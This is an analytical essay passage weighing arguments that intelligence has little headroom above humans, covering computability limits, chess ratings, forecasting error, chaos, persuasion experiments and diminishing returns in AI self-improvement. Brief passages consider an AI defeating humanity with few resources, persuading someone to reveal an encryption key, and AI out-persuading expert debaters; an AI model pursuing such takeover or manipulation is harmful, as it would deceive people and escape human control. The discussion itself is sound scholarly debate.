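If a problem is solved by checking every setting of a row of on/off switches, each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so a machine that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more switches. Even a machine running at Lloyd's physical limit on computing speed couldn't check every setting of 150 switches. On some problems, a speed superintelligence might therefore do only slightly better than a slower mind using the same method, which is one of the critics' best points.

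Computer scientists haven't proved that these problems need so many steps. For a large class of them, known as NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can also always find a solution quickly. Most experts think it can't. If they are right, then no possible reasoner can, as Raye correctly concludes.

A common type of encryption key has 256 bits, which makes it too long for either people or a superintelligence to guess. Even if Lloyd's ultimate laptop could try a key with every operation, trying them all would take about 7 × 10^18 years, roughly 500 million times the age of the universe. A quantum computer could in theory reduce the number of steps to about 2^128, but that is still about 3 × 10^38. A superintelligence would instead need to find a flaw in the system or persuade somebody to reveal the key.

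On other problems, a better method helps much more than a faster machine. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of places. In 2006 William Cook and colleagues proved which route was shortest through 85,900 points on a circuit, although there are more than 10^386,000 possible routes. Their program used geometry to exclude nearly all of them without checking each one. The problem is still hard in the worst case, but this circuit was easier than that.

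The computation needed to solve some problems grows exponentially with their size. This limits people and machines equally, but people are not near the limit. A computer can find the shortest route through a set of cities so large that a person with a pencil couldn't find it in a lifetime. It is uncertain whether a superintelligence would discover much better methods, because some problems may not have any.

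### Wiedermann's computability argument

In his 2012 paper *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence*, the Czech computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann bases his case on limits to computation. He treats thinking as a form of computation, but he doesn't think an ordinary Turing machine is a good model of a mind, because minds interact with their surroundings, change over time and have no fixed moment at which they finish.

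In his own model, a mind of fixed size can be in only a finite number of states, so it works like a finite automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as inputs arrive. A mind that can grow or evolve is like an endless series of these automata, each keeping some of the states of the one before. The series doesn't have to come from a program, since unpredictable events may determine how a species or a machine develops.

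Wiedermann and Jan van Leeuwen had proved that such a series is equivalent to a computer that receives "advice", which is outside information that may depend on how much input the computer has read but not on what the input was. The advice can be something that no program could calculate, so it can make a computer extremely powerful. For example, the computer could solve the halting problem for all 1,000-bit programs if it received advice identifying the one that runs longest before stopping. It would run that program and count its steps, and any other program still running after that many steps would never stop.

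More advice allows a computer to solve more problems, and Wiedermann shows that there are therefore infinite hierarchies of minds, each able to solve problems that the ones below can't. Some levels correspond roughly to human intelligence, and infinitely many are above it. He concludes that intelligence has no upper limit in theory, but he still argues against superintelligence, unlike the critics who say it is impossible because intelligence is bounded.

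Wiedermann argues that nobody can make use of the higher levels, because there is no known way to get the advice. He illustrates this with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with *k* states can take before it stops, if it starts with a blank tape. An international group of researchers proved in 2024 that the answer for five states is 47,176,870. For six states, Wiedermann cites a machine that runs for more than 10^2,879 steps, and researchers have since found others that run far longer. By comparison, the universe has performed at most 10^120 operations. As *k* increases, the answers grow faster than any function that a computer can calculate, so even exponential growth in computing power wouldn't keep up.

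He also proposes that the power of human minds is at or below the level that logicians call Σ₂, which contains questions of the form "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, some checkable condition holds?" One example is whether the twin primes, such as 11 and 13, ever run out, or in other words, whether there is a number *x* beyond which no *y* and *y* + 2 are both prime.

A machine can solve problems such as the halting problem (determining whether a given program will ever stop) only in a weak sense. For example, a light that is red while a program runs and turns green if the program stops will always settle on the right colour. But while the light is red, even after a century, we can't tell from it whether the program will ever stop.

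Wiedermann concludes that artificial minds will not solve problems that human minds can't solve even in principle. If superintelligence means being able to solve such problems, it will not exist. He adds that machines will be able to solve the problems people can solve in principle, and will do so much faster and more reliably.

That addition allows for most of what Bostrom means by superintelligence, since a machine could greatly exceed us in science, engineering and strategy without solving any uncomputable problem. Wiedermann's title is accurate only under his much stricter definition.

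The argument also depends on where he places human intelligence. His evidence for Σ₂ is partly Penrose's claim about mathematicians and partly the fact that people sometimes solve individual cases of problems that have no general solution, but ordinary programs do that too. He also proposes Σ₂ only as an upper limit. If people are far below that limit, as any mind with a finite brain and a finite life must be, machines could far surpass them without reaching it.

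Some writers hope that quantum computers could escape such limits by solving problems that no ordinary computer can solve in any amount of time, and so help to produce superintelligence. Grabowska and Gunia reply persuasively that there is no evidence for this, although quantum computers can be much faster at certain tasks. But they go too far when they infer from hard physical limits on computing power that quantum computers can't contribute to superintelligence at all. Like Kelly, they don't show that the limits are too low for superintelligence.

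### The universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has a more interesting reason for doubting that anything could be above us. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers". His argument is roughly this:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory.
2. A person can follow the steps of any program, using paper for extra memory.
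3. People can also create new explanations, and there is no kind of explanation that they are unable to create or understand.
4. So another mind could be superior to ours only in speed and memory, and we can improve our own with technology.

Deutsch thinks universality is all or nothing. Roman numerals become unwieldy for very large numbers, but with ten digits and a rule about their position we can write any number, and no other system could write more. Similarly, he thinks a mind either can explain anything that can be explained or is stuck within fixed limits, as other animals' minds are.

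Hall reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He uses "universality" to mean a level of learning ability at which a mind can improve itself without limit. His most persuasive evidence is the scientific community, which seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn in the long run. Scientists have replaced many of our natural intuitions, including the idea that the ground stands still. People can't picture four-dimensional objects, but they can learn to calculate with them and predict their properties. Hall thinks machines may eventually be faster and have larger memories than people, but will differ "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

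Hall is less sure that this applies to each of us. He suggests that the average person may be just below universality, and that it takes a community of people with the ability of research scientists to reach it. He also says that Newton and Einstein are generally thought to have seen things that ordinary people couldn't have seen however long they took. If so, human minds differ in quality, and it would be surprising if those differences stopped at the best human minds.

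The second step of Deutsch's argument is correct, but it proves little, and so does Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and needs about 350 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word or part of a word. A person doing one operation per second by hand would need about 11,000 years to produce one. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that someone who followed a program's rules by hand could give sensible answers in Chinese without understanding the language.

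So the argument depends on the third step, that people can create and understand any explanation. This may be true, since nobody has found an explanation that people definitely cannot understand. But we would have trouble recognising one, and Deutsch has no theorem about explanations comparable to Turing's theorem about computers.

Even if he is right, and no machine could have a thought that we couldn't reach with unlimited time and memory, this would rule out only a quality superintelligence defined by such thoughts. Speed and memory could still make a very large difference. Hall calculates that an AI with human abilities and a thousand times our speed could read a book in a second, write one in two or three hours, and do a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall finds it hard not to regard such a mind as strictly more powerful than ours.

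People also lack the time to do everything they could do in principle. Any careful person could in principle play chess perfectly by working through every possible line, because the rules are simple and the game is finite. Nobody has time to do this, so the best human players lose to computers. A person lives for about 2.5 billion seconds. If understanding a particular theory took a thousand years of study, a human universal explainer would die before finishing, while a mind a thousand times faster would need a year.

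Deutsch replies that we could speed ourselves up too, by adding hardware to our brains or moving our minds into computers. That might be possible one day, but it would close the gap between people and machines by making people superintelligent.

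## How much room particular tasks leave above human performance

Physics and logic leave much room above the human brain, but knowing this doesn't show how much better than people anything could be at a given task. The critics' repaired argument works only if headroom is small in a large share of domains. Nobody can measure the headroom of intelligence as a whole, but for some tasks mathematicians have worked out perfect play, or a machine already performs much better than people.

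### Noughts and crosses, and draughts

Tic-tac-toe, or noughts and crosses, leaves no room above human performance. It has only a few thousand possible positions, so anyone with some patience can work out the best move in each and draw even against a perfect opponent.

Extra skill at noughts and crosses can still help against a weaker opponent, though not against a careful adult. If X starts in a corner, only one of O's eight replies, the centre, avoids a forced loss. If X starts in the centre, four of the eight replies are safe. A corner is therefore the better start against a small child, and a very clever player might also learn which mistakes that child tends to make.

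Draughts on an eight-by-eight board has about 5 × 10^20 positions, far too many for a person to work through. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues used computers to prove that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The strongest human player, Marion Tinsley, lost only seven games in about 45 years, two of them to Schaeffer's program. The critics are therefore right that the best human was close to the limit at draughts.

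### Ratings in chess

Chess players measure their strength with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. A player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players expect half a point each. A player with a lead of 200 rating points expects 0.76, and one with a lead of 400 expects 0.91. After each game, a player who did better than expected gains rating points, and one who did worse loses some.

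Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in May 2014, the highest rating any person has had. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* roughly estimates the 2017 AlphaZero's rating at about 3500. The rating difference *D* would be −618 for Carlsen, so his expected score would be 0.028 per game, or about three points in 100 games, perhaps from six draws and no wins. This comparison is only approximate, because engines mostly play other engines and people mostly play other people, and ratings from separate groups don't compare exactly.

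The formula sets no upper limit on ratings. If one player won every game against another, the formula would make the difference between their ratings infinite. Guinn (2020) observes in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a paper on how far superintelligence could surpass people, that we couldn't tell from such a result whether the winner was twice as good or a million times as good.

Performance at chess has a limit. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a player who avoids serious mistakes can draw against a perfect opponent. Suppose today's best engine played 100 games against a perfect player, drew 90 and lost 10. It would score 45 out of 100, which would put its rating only 35 points below the perfect player's. A perfect player could therefore be rated just above the best engines and still hundreds of points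 above Carlsen. AlphaZero was not perfect, since it lost a few games to Stockfish.

Computers have calculated the correct result for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, so we know exactly where the limit of performance is. People play far below it. In some of these positions, the winning side needs more than 500 moves against the best defence. Grandmasters can't play such endings perfectly, and they have trouble saying what most of the moves are for.

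### Whether the best play looks strange

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that AlphaZero mostly played chess in ways people recognised, although it learned only by playing against itself. It rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries. When DeepMind's researchers examined its neural network, they found quantities that human players also work out, such as which side has more material, along with many that they couldn't interpret. Experts can usually say what its moves are for. The main lessons people have taken from it are to advance the pawns at the edge of the board a little more often and to be more willing to give up pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces.

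The essay concludes that a superintelligence would do much the same things as people, only better. This may be true of chess, where people seem to have found most of the important ideas. But Carlsen would expect only three points out of 100. A player who applies familiar ideas more accurately can be far stronger, so a lack of strange ideas is not evidence that there is little room above human performance.

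One reader of the essay suggested that superhuman play looks stranger in games that allow a richer choice of strategies, a range that runs from tic-tac-toe through chess to Go. Some evidence from Go supports this. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to try more new moves.

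Go professionals had stopped improving well below the limit of the game, though in 2015 somebody could reasonably have concluded from those decades of level performance that they were near it. The same mistake is possible with any task on which the best people have stopped improving and no machine has yet overtaken them.

### Handicaps

We can also measure a difference in skill by the handicap that cancels it. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, when machines first beat people at chess, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people back ahead. Since then, the machines' lead has grown to about 2.4 pawns. The chess expert Larry Kaufman values a pawn at roughly 200 rating points, so Carlsen's deficit of 618 points would be worth about three pawns, which is fairly close to 2.4 given how rough both estimates are.

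*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses Kaufman's figure of 200 rating points per pawn to argue that AlphaZero would lose to an ordinary grandmaster if it started without its queen. The handicap would reduce its effective rating to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 would then expect to score more than 99%. That estimate is unreliable, because Kaufman's figure may not hold for such a large handicap, and a program that set traps suited to human weaknesses might do better than one that played soundly.

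Hoel builds a larger argument on handicaps in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He supposes that a machine is 100 times smarter than a human at everything people do. Even a casual player could beat it at chess if it started with only its king and pawns. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, he thinks great human players with a 30-second head start would probably win consistently. He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a single agent has to defeat all of humanity. Because people would start with nearly all the resources, he says, no amount of intelligence would let the agent win consistently.

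Hoel is right that resources can outweigh skill, but the handicap in his chess example is enormous. A queen, two rooks, two bishops and two knights are worth 31 pawns by the usual count, about 13 times the machines' lead. He doesn't report any test of his StarCraft example. One of his readers replied that people might voluntarily hand over control of important decisions, so the contest with humanity may also start less unequally than he assumes.

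Hoel's argument is about what a superintelligence could achieve with few resources. He assumes for the sake of argument that one exists, so his argument does not support the critics' claim that superintelligence is impossible.

### Irreducible error

Unlike a chess player, someone predicting an election can't see everything that matters, and part of the result may depend on chance. Irreducible error is the part of a prediction error that no predictor can remove, because the outcome depends on chance or unavailable information.

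Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Of that, 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome and 0.04 from the forecaster's error. A forecaster who says 70% eliminates the error and has an expected score of 0.21. Nobody with the same information can expect a lower score, however intelligent they are.

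The words "with the same information" matter because a forecaster with more information can do better. Suppose a private poll would show that the candidate is in one of two equally likely situations, with either a 95% or a 45% chance of winning. The average chance is still 70%, but a forecaster who sees the poll has an expected score of about 0.15. Some of the error that looked irreducible was due to missing information. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) makes this point in general, distinguishing error that better data and methods could remove from error due to real randomness. We can rarely tell from past forecasts how much of the remaining error is of each kind.

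### Chaos

Even without any randomness, some systems are very hard to predict because small errors grow exponentially. Such systems are called chaotic. If the initial error is *e* and it doubles every *d* days, a forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerable maximum *M*, which takes

*T* = *d* · log₂(*M*/*e*)

Halving the initial error adds just one doubling time to *T*. For example, suppose the error in an object's predicted position doubles every day, and the prediction becomes useless once it is wrong by a kilometre:

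| Initial error | Useful for |
|---|---|
| 1 metre | 10 days |
| 50 centimetres | 11 days |
| 1 millimetre | 20 days |
| 1 micrometre | 30 days |

A measurement a million times more accurate makes the forecast last only three times as long.

Guinn gets similar results from simulations. In one, he repeatedly squares a number and subtracts 1.9, starting from 0.5, and treats the result as an object's position in metres at each second. If the initial measurement is wrong by one ten-billionth of a metre, the prediction holds for 49 seconds. With a million times more accuracy, it holds for 74 seconds. Measuring to the Planck length (about 10^(−35) metres), which he takes to be the limit of measurement, would extend the forecast by a factor of only 3.14. In a simulation of three bodies moving under gravity, the corresponding increase was from 1,865 to 10,394 seconds.

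He defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan for it. An exponential increase in knowledge may then produce only a linear increase in foresight, so he concludes that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people, if at all.

The mathematics is right, and it is a serious objection to the idea that a superintelligence would foresee everything. But it doesn't show that people are close to the limit on most tasks. Many useful predictions are about systems where errors grow slowly, such as eclipses, which astronomers can predict centuries ahead. Weather is much harder to predict, and Guinn cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at about 15 or 16 days, however good the data. Day-to-day forecasts are currently useful for about ten days, so even they have some room to improve.

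People also manage chaotic or unstable systems without predicting them far ahead. You can balance a broom on your hand without knowing where it will be in a minute, because you keep correcting its position. One of Hoel's readers similarly argues that a good plan may work in any weather, in response to his claim that a machine unable to predict next week's weather couldn't conquer the world.

Small advantages in prediction can also matter a lot in a competition. Guinn himself says that a trader who sees five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market. He estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60% to 70% of games. So a machine with only slightly better foresight than a person might still beat that person most of the time.

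### How predictable world events are

Elections and wars are harder to predict than eclipses but easier than coin tosses. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a debate about how close the best human forecasters are to the limit of what can be predicted. Daniel Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film takings. He thinks the remaining uncertainty may be mostly irreducible.

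The essay replies that sport is an unusual case. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than the score for saying 50% every time. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where many questions concern world politics, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. This difference is a good reason not to apply the figures for sport to politics. But it shows how much uncertainty people have already removed, not how much more anyone could remove.

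The essay uses a scale to guess how much room for improvement remains. An average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight about 100. The essay then supposes that the best possible AI would improve on people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. The last column gives the average probability that such an AI would assign to an event that does happen, when the market probability is 50%.

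| Size of the improvement | AI's score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, a leading team, over ordinary expert forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess machines over the best people | 85 | 62% |

An increase from 50% to 54% is more significant than it looks. Suppose a forecaster takes many questions that the market puts at 50% and correctly sorts them into two equal groups, one with a 64% chance and the other with a 36% chance. Among the events that happen, the average forecast is 54%. A gambler who could do this would win 64% of even-money bets. To reach an average of 62%, the forecaster would need to sort the questions into groups with chances of about 75% and 25%.

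These are guesses based on rough comparisons, and the author admits relying partly on AI for the calculations. A more solid observation behind them is that Samotsvety consistently does better than ordinary expert forecasters, so those experts can't have been at the limit.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most specific version of the view that people are near the limit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that machines far surpass us at chess, but think there are relatively few real-world mental tasks where this can happen. In many other areas, they expect irreducible error to be high and human performance to be "essentially near that limit". They name forecasting and persuasion as two examples and make a prediction about each:

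- AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.
- The same will be true of persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a world where AI is far more advanced than it is today, so this view isn't based on a belief that AI will stop improving.

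AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It says that if there is a universal limit on how little data a learner needs, we have no prior reason to put it at the human level, especially since people differ so much from one another. That is a fair reply to anyone who merely assumes that people are near the limit, but Narayanan and Kapoor name particular tasks and make predictions that could be proved wrong.

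*ai is not normal technology* claims that both predictions are already failing. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The institute's trend line showed the models matching superforecasters by mid-2027. That would not prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong, because they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. If the models match superforecasters and then stop improving, it will be evidence in their favour.

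In September 2026 an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which entrants forecast current events over several months. The win counts against the idea that AI forecasters are still clearly worse than good human ones, but it isn't a proper test of the prediction. First place in a single tournament depends partly on luck. If ten equally good entrants compete, each has a one in ten chance of winning, so an AI only as good as the best people would win sooner or later. The cup's questions also go beyond geopolitics, and its human entrants are not necessarily trained teams with tools.

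A proper test would give several hundred geopolitical questions to the best AI and to teams of professional forecasters using their own software, then measure the difference in accuracy. If the AI won by a wide margin, that would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong about forecasting.

### Experiments on persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

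The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion compared with the control group, in points out of 100.

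| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none of the 318 estimates was higher than AI's average.

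Most of the advantage seems to have come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to roughly a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims had more effect, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims.

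This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. At the same speed, AI was no better than trained debaters, as we would expect if the debaters were already choosing their arguments about as well as anyone could. But we would also expect this if both were well below the limit and happened to be equal.

But their essay treats speed as irrelevant to most real-world tasks, whereas speed made a large difference in these conversations. The elite debaters hardly differed from one another in persuasiveness. They had probably reached the limit of what a person can type in 14 minutes, which, without the AI for comparison, could have been mistaken for the limit of the task. For Bostrom's purposes, the AI's greater persuasiveness counts even if it comes from writing faster.

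In the last experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

Neither result tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. People give up nothing when they change their opinion of a policy, and very little when they give away part of a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected in their essay to a similar test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity of their own accord. The human persuaders also worked alone, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI. A team with a library of prepared paragraphs might have matched AI's speed.

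The experiments do count against the broader claim that human persuaders are near the limit, because AI can do considerably better than world champion debaters in text conversations with strangers. The advantage shrank over time, however. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

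*ai is not normal technology* also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases are closer to persuading people to act against their own interests. But they don't show that chatbots are better at such persuasion than people, since we have no comparison with human persuaders and can't be sure how much the conversations contributed.

### Engineering and mathematics

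In parts of engineering, we know the limit and are fairly close to it. A power station that burns gas at 1,600°C and releases its waste heat at 15°C can turn at most about 85% of the heat into work, by a law Sadi Carnot discovered in 1824. The best stations reach over 60%, so a better design could increase the electricity from the same gas by at most about 40%. There may be more room for improvement elsewhere, such as in the cost of building a station or of replacing it with something else.

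Mathematics has no known limit of this kind. No computable formula can use the length of a statement to give a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. With such a formula, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length, and Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for every statement. As statements get longer, the length of proof they can require must therefore grow faster than any formula we could calculate. Some short statements must have extremely long proofs, and there are always harder theorems to prove, however good a mathematician becomes.

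That doesn't show how many interesting theorems are just beyond human reach. One way to find out is to give machines problems that people haven't solved. Epoch AI did this in September 2026 with FrontierMath Erdős, a set named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. In the fixed-budget run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems.

The two solutions show that a machine could find answers people had not found. They are weak evidence that machines are much better than mathematicians, who have spent little time on many of Erdős's problems and might have solved those two if they had tried harder. The other 66 leave plenty of room for both people and machines to improve, unless some of them turn out to have no proof or disproof.

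Machines have settled some questions in a way that no person could. One is whether you can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to show that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes. At 1,000 characters a minute, a person would need about 380,000 years to read it. Nobody knows whether there is a proof short enough for people to follow.

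## Whether self-improvement meets diminishing returns

Even if intelligence far above the human level is possible, machines may never reach it. Good and Chalmers expected machines to become far more intelligent than us by designing better machines. Whether they do depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. If improvements get harder, progress will slow down, but slow progress can still add up to a very large increase in intelligence.

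### Optimization power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the process with a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, adjusted for quality, that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. A self-improving machine does some of this work itself, so the optimization power applied to it grows as it becomes more intelligent. Its recalcitrance may rise or fall at the same time.

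Suppose the machine does all the work, and the effort it supplies is proportional to its intelligence *I*. If recalcitrance is also some power of *I*, the formula becomes

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*r*

where *c* is a constant. This is Ord's equation for self-improving AI with different letters. The exponent *r* is 1 if recalcitrance stays the same, lower if it rises and higher if it falls. If *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 1 per year, the results are:

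| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | *r* | *I* after 1 year | *I* after 10 years | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quadruples | −1 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 500,000 years |
| doubles | 0 | 2 | 11 | 999 years |
| rises by 41% | 0.5 | 2.3 | 36 | 61 years |
| stays the same | 1 | 2.7 | 22,026 | 7 years |
| halves | 2 | infinite | – | just under 1 year |

In the first three rows, the percentage growth rate falls as the machine improves, which is what people usually mean by diminishing returns. But intelligence still has no upper limit in any of them.

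The total of a series of improvements may or may not have a limit. If each improvement is half the size of the last, as in McDermott's objection to Chalmers, the total has a limit, because 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1. If a machine instead gains 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the gains also shrink towards zero, but their total passes every limit. This is because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is the sum of the next four gains, the next eight, and so on, doubling the number of gains each time.

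But growth of this kind is extremely slow. The total passes 5 after 83 gains and 10 after 12,367, and it would take about 10^43 gains to pass 100. A machine that improved quickly but could never pass 1,000 would, for all practical purposes, be far more intelligent than one that improved this slowly without limit. How much improvement happens in a reasonable time therefore matters more for superintelligence than whether improvement can continue forever.

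### Felten's evidence from chess

In another post for Princeton CITP, Felten compares designing machines to playing chess. Computer chess ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing machines is similar, a machine that becomes many times more intelligent gets only slightly better at designing its successor.

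Felten calculates that if the rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence after a time *T* would be roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. This is barely faster than linear growth, so there would be no explosion. Between *T* = 100 and *T* = 1,000, for example, intelligence would increase about fifteenfold, compared with tenfold under linear growth.

He also points out that exponential growth is not always an explosion. Money earning 1% interest grows exponentially, but it doesn't make anyone suddenly rich. Computing power has increased about ten-billion-fold over several decades, but he thinks its effect on society has been gradual because computing power is hard to turn into things people value, such as better health.

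Progress in chess looks like a straight line partly because of the rating scale. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds by ten, counting a draw as half a win. A program that gained 40 points a year would be a 10 to 1 favorite over its original version after ten years, 100 to 1 after twenty and 1,000 to 1 after thirty. Its progress would be linear in rating points but exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how much better a machine would be at designing machines.

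Felten admits that we can't know whether machine design is like chess, though as a computer scientist who has studied the subject he finds it very plausible. His evidence casts doubt on Good's word "unquestionably", but it isn't evidence that machines will stop improving. It comes from chess, which machines went on to play far better than any human.

### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) makes a thorough case against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would grow fast enough for long enough to reach that level, and concludes that those who predict it haven't met the burden of proof. He doesn't argue that such growth is physically impossible.

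Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In the version of Bostrom's model he describes, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Real quantities tend not to keep growing this way. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model published in 1960, it became infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion. This is a good reason not to extend a curve indefinitely. But the population has more than doubled since its growth began to slow in the 1960s, so we also have to ask how far intelligence would grow.

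Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first, much as people fishing in a pond first catch the slow fish near the surface. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but in the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the power of computer chips every two years rose 18-fold. Thorstad thinks machines would have the same trouble, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from whoever is trying to solve it.

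That seems right, but the chip figures also show how much growth is possible despite diminishing returns. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies a chip's power by about three million. If the chips had been doing the research, a chip three million times as powerful would only have needed to do 18 times as much useful research to keep up the pace. A self-improving machine can keep improving at the same pace as long as the amount of research it does grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

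The figures also complicate Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. Bostrom supposed that constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, which would mean that recalcitrance fell as capacity rose. Thorstad correctly answers that the effort was not constant, and infers that recalcitrance rose. That is true of the effort needed per doubling, but Bostrom's formula uses the effort needed per unit of capacity, which fell more than 100,000-fold for chips.

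Thorstad objects that a bottleneck, a single slow step, can hold back a whole process. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, making everything else infinitely fast makes the program only ten times faster. Improving AI involves mining, building factories and generating electricity, which nobody can make thousands of times faster overnight. Engineers can sometimes remove or work around a bottleneck, but they can't count on doing so every time.

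He adds that physical constraints slow growth down. His examples are that new chip factories cost billions of dollars and that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Developers can run into such obstacles long before they reach the limits on computation that Lloyd calculated.

The last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the things that produce it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

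If this is right, it weakens the comparison with chips, since a much faster machine might not do even 18 times as much useful research. But the reply to Felten's evidence applies here too, because a linear improvement on one scale can be exponential on another. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure on which performance grows exponentially, and said nobody had. METR has since provided one, the time horizon, which rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, in under two and a half years.

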